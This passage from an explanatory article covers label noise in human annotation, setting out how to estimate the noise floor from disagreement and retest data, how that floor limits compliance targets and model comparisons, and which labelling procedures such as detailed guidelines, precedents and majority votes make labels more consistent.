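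The direct method underestimates the floor when there are few labels per item. Suppose people are equally likely to give an item either of two labels, so its floor is 50%. With three labels, all three agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise one differs from the other two. The minority share therefore averages only 25%. Even with 50 labels, it averages about 44%.

Three people labelled conversations under Cisco's rules on non-violent crime and split on 30.1% of them. The minority therefore supplied 10% of the labels, and the average pair of people disagreed on 20% of the conversations. If the three are typical of a larger group, the formula for the floor also works with disagreement between two people in place of the change rate. It shows that between 11.3% and 20% of labels would differ from the best common answer, so 10% is too low an estimate of the floor.

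Change rates don't have this bias, because two labels are enough to observe whether an answer changed, but they give a range instead of a single figure. Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no might avoid both problems, although *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that subjective or biased probabilities can distort the estimate.

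Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, compared several ways to correct for having few labels per text. In a dataset of 57,828 texts with about 3.4 annotators each, the estimated floor for sorting texts into seven emotion classes ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the method. A classifier's error rate was 38.8%, which is about at the floor by the highest estimate but well above it by the lowest. Inoshita's only firm conclusion is that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

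That conclusion rests on a cautious estimate that first removes apparent carelessness by annotators. This makes sense for estimating how predictable careful labels would be. But if the same annotators will produce the fresh labels, they will make the same kinds of slips, and the noise floor should include those slips.

Other researchers assume that each item has a correct answer and estimate how many labels are wrong. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting when a speaker in a Tamil phone call has finished their turn. One listener checked 197 clips, from which the researchers estimated that 99.3% of the labels were correct where two sources of labels agreed and 93.5% where they didn't, or 97.1% overall. A model that scored much above 97.1% would have to be repeating labelling errors. The best model scored 86.13%, so label quality was not limiting its score.

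When there is a correct answer, a program can be more accurate than its score indicates. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. Applying this to borderline cases requires an argument that the minority labels are mistakes. Calculating the noise floor doesn't require that argument, because any label that differs from the fixed answer counts as a miss. For the same reason, the noise floor can't be used to determine why the labels vary. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of labelling problems (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity), all of which can raise the floor.

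### Compliance targets

A target for agreement with single labels has to allow for the noise floor. On the 1978 items, a program that gives everyone the same answers can match at most 83% of the labels, so even the best such program would miss a 95% target. On a test set with a 40% change rate, even answers tailored to each person couldn't match more than 72%, so a 90% target is impossible to meet. A developer who reports 90% on such a test has probably used different labels.

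A good program can also match people's labels more often than those people repeat them. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to make the same point about agreement between people. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives a real example in which four people scored 168 images. The average pair gave the same score 57.6% of the time, while an automatic judge matched the majority score 67.9% of the time. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the judge with a majority, which is steadier than any one person. The judge's kappa against each person separately was 0.53 to 0.58, while the average between pairs of people was 0.53.

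A program can match the food agency's published list perfectly by memorising it, whatever the noise floor. To find out whether the program applies the rule as people would, the agency has to test it on fresh labels, where the noise floor limits agreement.

Single scores also vary by chance. Suppose a list has 70 clear items, which everyone labels the same way, and 30 borderline items that each split people 70 to 30. The best fixed answers match 91% of labels on average. But if one person labels each item again, the score against those new labels will usually fall between 86% and 96%. So a program that scores 94% hasn't necessarily beaten the floor, and one that scores 88% may have given the best answer every time.

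### Comparing two models

Label noise makes the difference between two models look smaller. Dorner and Hardt (2024) show in *Don't Label Twice* that the expected measured gap between two models is 2*q* − 1 times the true gap, if each label matches the majority view of the whole population with probability *q*, independently of the models' errors. On items where people split 70 to 30, *q* is 0.7, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 4 on average.

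Suppose model A gives the more common answer to all 100 items in the list, and model B differs only in giving the less common answer to 10 of the borderline ones. A should score 91% and B 87%, but with one fresh label per item, B will tie or win about 15% of the time. If the models differed only on items where either label was equally likely, no number of labels would separate them, and there would be no reason to prefer either model's answers.

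Labelling more items helps more than collecting extra labels for the same items. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label for each of many items gives the best chance of picking the better of two yes-or-no classifiers. For example, if *q* is 0.8, taking the majority of three labels raises the factor from 0.6 to 0.79. This has the same effect as labelling about 1.7 times as many items once each, but the same number of labels could have covered three times as many. The result can fail if the noise favours the worse model or if new items are expensive to obtain.

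Some existing tests may already be too small. Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, concluded that a common dataset for detecting controversial topics could no longer distinguish between the best methods at its level of agreement. Systems that recommend products or films have a similar problem, and researchers in that field call the noise floor the magic barrier. In an experiment in *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017), only 35% of users always gave an item the same rating when they rated it repeatedly. The ranking of three recommender systems depended on which round of ratings the researchers used.

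### Clear cases

A high noise floor on borderline items does not excuse mistakes on clear ones. Suppose a third model, C, gives the best answer to all 30 borderline items but gets 4 of the 70 clear items wrong. Its expected score is 87%, the same as B's. B took the minority side on ten questions that divide people, while C's four mistakes on clear items could include calling spinach a fruit or labelling an obvious death threat harmless.

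Clear items therefore need a separate score and a much stricter target. If people mislabel 2% of them by mistake, a program that gets every item right will match 98% of the labels. It should have one or two mismatches in 70 items, so four or five are reason enough to look at the individual items. The person checking can usually see at once whether the program or the labeller was wrong, which is seldom possible with a borderline item such as an olive.

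## Which changes to the labelling procedure help

Asking for labels differently may lower the noise floor. However, several popular changes have little or no effect on consistency, and some make labels more consistent without making them more correct.

### An "unsure" option

Someone who can't decide whether an olive is a fruit could give the same answer if asked twice, by saying both times that they can't decide. Hampton, Aina and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments in *The Rumsfeld Effect* (2012).

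In the first, 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half could answer only "true" or "false". The others could say that they were 100% sure a statement was true, 100% sure it was false, or not 100% sure either way.

People with three options have more ways to change their answer. To adjust for this, the researchers counted how often people were consistent in choosing or not choosing "100% sure it's true", did the same for "100% sure it's false", and averaged the two figures. On this measure, consistency on category statements was 82% with two options and 81% with three, while consistency on general knowledge rose from 82% to 90%.

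The second experiment used only categories, with 62 students, 132 items and a gap of two weeks. It was large enough to detect a gain of two percentage points with 95% probability, but found almost no difference. In the third, 44 students judged statements about general knowledge, their own aspirations, and moral and religious beliefs such as "Abortion is acceptable" and "Heaven and Hell exist".

| Statements | Experiment | Consistency, two options | Consistency, three options |
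|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 1 | 82% | 81% |
| General knowledge | 1 | 82% | 90% |
| Events in one's own life | 1 | 88% | 86% |
| Categories | 2 | 83% | 84% |
| General knowledge | 3 | About 81% | About 92% |
| Moral and religious beliefs | 3 | About 91% | About 88% |
| Aspirations | 3 | About 91% | About 89% |

Only general knowledge showed a reliable gain. The small drops for beliefs and aspirations could be due to chance.

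In the fourth experiment, 40 students used a single scale with four answers: sure it's true, probably true, probably false and sure it's false. Hampton and colleagues could then split the same person's answers at different points and compare the results. For general knowledge, answers in the two rounds correlated at 0.77 when the split was between true and false, and at 0.83 and 0.88 when it separated one "sure" answer from the other three. For categories and for likes and dislikes, such as "I like spinach", the position of the split made no significant difference.

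The threshold model predicts the result for categories. An "unsure" option replaces one threshold with two, neither steadier than the original. An item halfway between them may now get "unsure" every time, but an item that used to get an easy "yes" may fall near the threshold between "definitely" and "unsure", and people will waver on that item instead. In the second experiment, people repeated their exact answer 83% of the time with two options and 74% with three.

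General knowledge is different because people can consistently not know an answer. Someone who has no idea when the first email was sent still won't know next week, so they can say "unsure" both times, whereas a forced guess may change. In the first experiment, people repeated 81% of their "unsure" answers about general knowledge but only 54% of those about categories. When people are asked to categorize something like an olive, they nearly always know something relevant and have to weigh it up again each time.

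Being sure didn't prevent reversals either. In the first experiment, 7% of all answers about categories went from "100% sure" one way to "100% sure" the other way within a week.

A designer should therefore offer the option "I don't know what this is", which removes some guessing and has little downside. A general "unsure" option may still be worth including if people dislike forced choices, but it won't lower the change rate for familiar items. One person's "unsure" is also a poor way to identify a borderline case, because the same person may well give a definite answer next time.

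### Stating a purpose

People might also change their answers because nobody has told them what the classification is for. A person deciding whether a television is furniture could think about how a living room looks one time and where to put electrical outlets the next.

Hampton, Dubois and Yeh had three groups of 20 students classify the same 192 items and repeat the task three to four weeks later. One group received no purpose for the classification. Another received practical purposes, such as helping staff find products in a store's database. The third received official ones, such as a food agency's regulation on vegetables.

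| Purpose | Nonmodal responses | Change rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 10% |
| Practical | 17.1% | 9% |
| Official | 18.0% | 11% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points in either measure, but could have missed one of two or three points.

The store database was a partial exception. With that purpose, the change rate for tools was 10%, compared with 13% without a purpose, and the share of nonmodal responses was 17%, compared with 24%. For furniture, the change rate was 7%, compared with 11%, but people disagreed with each other about as much as they did without a purpose. They seem to have pictured the departments of a real store, where a refrigerator is with the electrical goods, which helped by giving them an existing classification to copy.

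The students may not have taken the stories seriously, so in a second experiment 40 others explained the purpose aloud and spent a minute considering how they would decide. Answers that differed from the most common one made up 17% of responses with the practical purposes and 21% with the official ones. Thinking harder about a regulation may have led each person to invent a different rule. In a third experiment, people could give degrees of membership, and they were no more likely to treat membership as all-or-nothing when the purpose was official.

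The official stories stressed the importance of correct classification but included no criterion for it. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh had deliberately avoided purposes that favoured particular items. They expect a foundation promoting public fitness would get more "yes" answers for disco dancing and fewer for chess. A purpose like that helps people choose a criterion. The food agency would probably gain more by telling its panel that the checks are meant to catch pesticide on leaves than by telling it to be fair to farmers.

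### More detailed guidelines

The best evidence for detailed guidelines comes from an experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinion, another received a short definition of hate speech, and the third received detailed guidelines. Two people in the same group agreed on 73.9% of the posts when giving their opinion, 72.5% with the short definition and 93.7% with the detailed guidelines. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to larger groups, was 0.20, 0.15 and 0.78, in the same order.

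The short definition evidently left people to rely on their own opinions. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) also compared 25 people who saw Twitter's definition with 31 who saw none, and agreement was very low in both groups.

Nobody in the 2021 experiment labelled the posts twice, but their disagreement with each other puts a rough upper limit on their change rate. That limit is about 6% with the detailed guidelines and 27.5% with the short definition.

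Length alone doesn't explain the gain. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people rate news articles for four kinds of bias, using definitions that varied in length and content. For "linguistic bias", the average rating was 3.8 out of 6 when the definition was about biased word choice and 3.0 when it was about demeaning labels. Longer versions, which added explanations and examples of the same idea, raised the average by about a quarter of a point for linguistic bias and had no clear effect on the other three kinds. They also produced only slightly higher agreement. This suggests that definitions affect ratings mainly through the criterion they set.

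A guideline can also cover cases where considerations conflict. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts for whether each discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases, and relabelled the texts. Their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. But they had written the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts, so the rules might improve agreement less among other people.

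Breaking one hard question into several easier ones can also raise agreement. In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group applied the definition in Malta's criminal code directly. Another answered narrower questions, including whether a comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a suggestion or threat. The researchers worked out the yes or no label from those answers, and agreement was higher than in the first group.

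Practice without better rules did much less in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, where agreement between annotators barely changed over a long project.

| Change to the procedure | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed guidelines instead of a short definition (Röttger and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Clearer rules for the same texts (Nakamura and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.64 |
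| Several narrow questions instead of one (*Annotating for Hate Speech*) | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| A longer version of the same definition (Wessel and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Practice alone (*How Annotation Trains Annotators*) | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The studies used different tasks and statistics, so the two figures in a row are comparable but the rows aren't.

Labelling in batches helps designers find gaps in their guidelines. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines after each batch. They chose the same error type 63% of the time in the first batch, 69% in the second and 76% in the third. Both annotators also wrote the paper, so some of the gain may have come from an understanding they shared but never wrote down. Giving the guidelines to someone who missed the discussions would test this.

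Written rules don't help if they only replace one vague phrase with another. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the rules for sorting camera images distinguished "substantial cloud overlap" from "mostly or completely hidden". One annotator labelled 232 images in May and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact labels. But among the 161 images that got a visibility class both times, 89% stayed in the same broad group, good or poor. If a decision needs only the broad groups, merging the finer categories is probably the easiest way to make labels more consistent.

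Detailed rules also take time to write, learn and look up. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) lists six tasks with five annotators each. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 90% of items in the task with the shortest guidelines, about 3,900 characters, but on only 45% in the task with the longest, about 27,500. The long guidelines didn't remove the disagreement, though they may not have caused it, since harder tasks need more explanation.

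A rule can also be consistent and wrong for its purpose. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of counting a keyword, which anyone can repeat exactly but may not measure what the researcher wanted. The food agency could define a vegetable as anything named on a list of ten words. Its labellers would rarely change their answers, but the inspectors might check the wrong produce.

### Reference examples and counterbalanced order

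Reference examples that stay on the screen give people a standard that doesn't depend on memory. That may be why the colour experiments found no order effect when people matched shades to visible samples. Examples may also limit drift during a long session, because labellers can look back at what counted as "rude" at the start.

Labelled examples work best when all the items lie on one scale. If labellers can see a shade of tomato that counts as ripe and a slightly greener one that doesn't, they only have to judge the tomatoes between the two. Chess and hiking are harder to place between examples of sports and non-sports. A labeller who sees football listed as a sport still doesn't know whether it counts because of the competition or the physical effort, so the examples need to include activities that have only one of the two.

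Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether examples help on more realistic material. They asked 95 people either to moderate comments from three Reddit communities or to rate how toxic posts were, then compared the answers with recorded decisions for each community or group. Some people saw written rules, and others saw 15 similar past cases with their outcomes. In four of the five groups, people who saw the cases but could still decide for themselves did not match the record significantly better than people who saw rules. In the fifth, they did better by 20 percentage points.

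Counterbalancing, or giving different people different orders, is very easy on a computer. Like giving each person a separate random order, it stops a single order from skewing the results for particular items, but it doesn't make anyone's answers more consistent. The designer should keep the results for each order as well as the average, because a large difference between orders shows that the item is sensitive to order.

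### Repeated labels and majority votes

Another option is to accept that labels vary and collect several for each item. Suppose each label has a probability *p* of being the usual answer, independently of the others. The chance that most of five labels give the usual answer is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The three terms are the chances of getting that answer exactly three, four and five times.

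| Chance of the usual answer, *p* | One label | Majority of five | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 59% | 65% |

Voting therefore helps least on the items where labels are most evenly split. With *p* = 0.55, it would take about 95 labels for the vote to return the usual answer 84% of the time, compared with five labels when *p* = 0.7. The usual answer may not be worth finding for such items, since nearly as many labels disagree with it as agree.

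If only the majority of five labels matters, labelling can stop as soon as three agree, because the remaining labels couldn't change the result. For a list with 70 clear items and 30 items with *p* = 0.7, this takes about 327 labels on average instead of 500.

The calculation assumes that labels are independent, but five labels from one session often aren't. Suppose a person thinks of sport as competition in 75% of sessions and as physical effort in the other 25%. They call chess a sport 90% of the time in competition sessions and 10% of the time in effort sessions. Overall, they say "yes" 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of the time.

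Five labels from five separate sessions would give a majority of "yes" 84% of the time, as in the table. If all five come from one session, the majority will nearly always follow that session's criterion. It will be "yes" about 99% of the time in a competition session and 1% of the time in an effort session, which averages just under 75% across sessions. Collecting more labels from the same session could not raise this above 75%.

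A standard formula shows how much information the shared criterion costs. If *n* labels from one session have an average correlation of *ρ*, they estimate the person's usual share of "yes" answers about as precisely as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent labels. In this example *ρ* is about 0.57, so the five labels are worth only about 1.5. Spreading them over several weeks is slower, and some people will drop out, but each label then tells the designer more.

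Labels from five different people are usually easier to collect than five labels from the same person. The majority label estimates the group's usual answer, which may differ from any one person's. The five people can also share a criterion if the same trainer taught them or they have just discussed the previous batch.

### Keeping the distribution

A majority vote gives an item the same label whether 51% or 99% of people chose that label. Keeping the individual labels lets whoever uses the list see which items divide people and choose a cut-off to suit the decision. Suppose the agency thinks disappointing a buyer who expects a check on parsley is four times as bad as annoying one who considers the check needless. It should then include every item that more than 20% of people would cover, because 4 × *p* exceeds 1 − *p* when *p*, the share who would cover the item, is above 20%.

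Nakamura and colleagues show how to report totals without forcing a yes-or-no answer on every item. If 60 of 100 kinds of produce clearly belong on the list, 25 clearly don't and 15 are ambiguous, the share that belongs is between 60% (counting every ambiguous item as a "no") and 75% (counting every one as a "yes"). If a large share of the items are ambiguous, the range becomes too wide to be useful, which is a reason to revisit the rule.

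Estimating the distribution of people's judgments takes more labels than finding the majority view. With five labels, an item that 70% of people would label "yes" gets a unanimous "yes" 17% of the time. Estimating that 70% to within 10 points takes about 80 labels. Röttger and colleagues note that a representative picture of people's beliefs can require dozens or hundreds of annotators. Stopping once three labels agree would also distort the shares, so designers who want a distribution should fix the number of labels in advance.

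Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset, along with details such as when each label was made. Retest data also has to show who gave each label and in which round.

### Settling hard cases by recorded decision

Once the agency has decided what to do about parsley, it can write down the ruling and require its labellers to follow it.

Chen and Zhang also tested a version of this. Labellers marked which of the 15 past cases were good precedents for the new one, and the outcomes of those cases then determined the decision, regardless of the labeller's own preference. In the four groups where free use of the same cases hadn't clearly helped, the binding version matched the record better than written rules, by 16 to 23 percentage points. In the fifth group, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the gain was only 3 points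 and could have been due to chance. Precedents are therefore not always better than rules, and the two can be combined.

The agency's ruling would make labels consistent whichever way it went. Before the ruling, people who say "covered" 70% of the time have a change rate of 42% for parsley. If the agency decides by coin toss and everyone follows the ruling, the change rate falls to zero whether the ruling is "covered" or "not covered". Agreement after a ruling therefore doesn't show that the word "vegetable" already applied to parsley, or that the agency discovered anything. To argue for that, the agency would need evidence that doesn't depend on people following the ruling.

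An agency that classifies parsley as a vegetable may have good reasons, such as how growers handle it, and should record them. The reasons help labellers decide whether the ruling extends to mint. Without them, labellers may reason that mint is like parsley, dried mint is like mint and tea is like dried mint, and end up classifying tea as a vegetable. This is less likely if the agency also records a ruling that a similar item is not covered, and if labellers compare new cases with the original rulings instead of the latest extension.

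Each ruling also needs a date and a way to reverse it. Rulings lower the noise floor only for labels from people who apply them, so they don't help with labels from shoppers who have never seen them.

### A procedure to follow

1. Run a pilot with yes-or-no questions and a separate "I don't know what this is" option. Ask some people the same questions again a few weeks later, and give each person a new random order in each round.
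2. Look at the items that changed or divided people, and match the remedy to the cause. Harvey and colleagues recommend feedback or retraining for people who didn't follow the instructions, clearer instructions if the rule leaves the answer open, and reprocessing or removing items that don't contain enough information. Refusing to pay people for disagreeing won't repair an unclear rule.
3. Choose a criterion, and write down what to include, what to exclude and how to treat mixed cases. Merge any categories that the final decision doesn't need to distinguish.
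4. Test the rule on new items with people who didn't help to write it. Revise it until further changes stop reducing disagreement.
5. Collect the main labels in separate random orders, with a few reference examples on both sides of the boundary. Spread repeated labels over several sessions.
6. Save every label with the person, date, session and position in the list, even if the published list will show only one answer per item.
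7. Give the remaining hard cases to someone with the authority to decide them. Publish each ruling with its reason and date, and mark it as a ruling so that nobody mistakes it for unanimous agreement.
8. Retest the finished procedure on fresh items, and calculate the noise floor from that retest instead of the pilot. Report the clear items separately.
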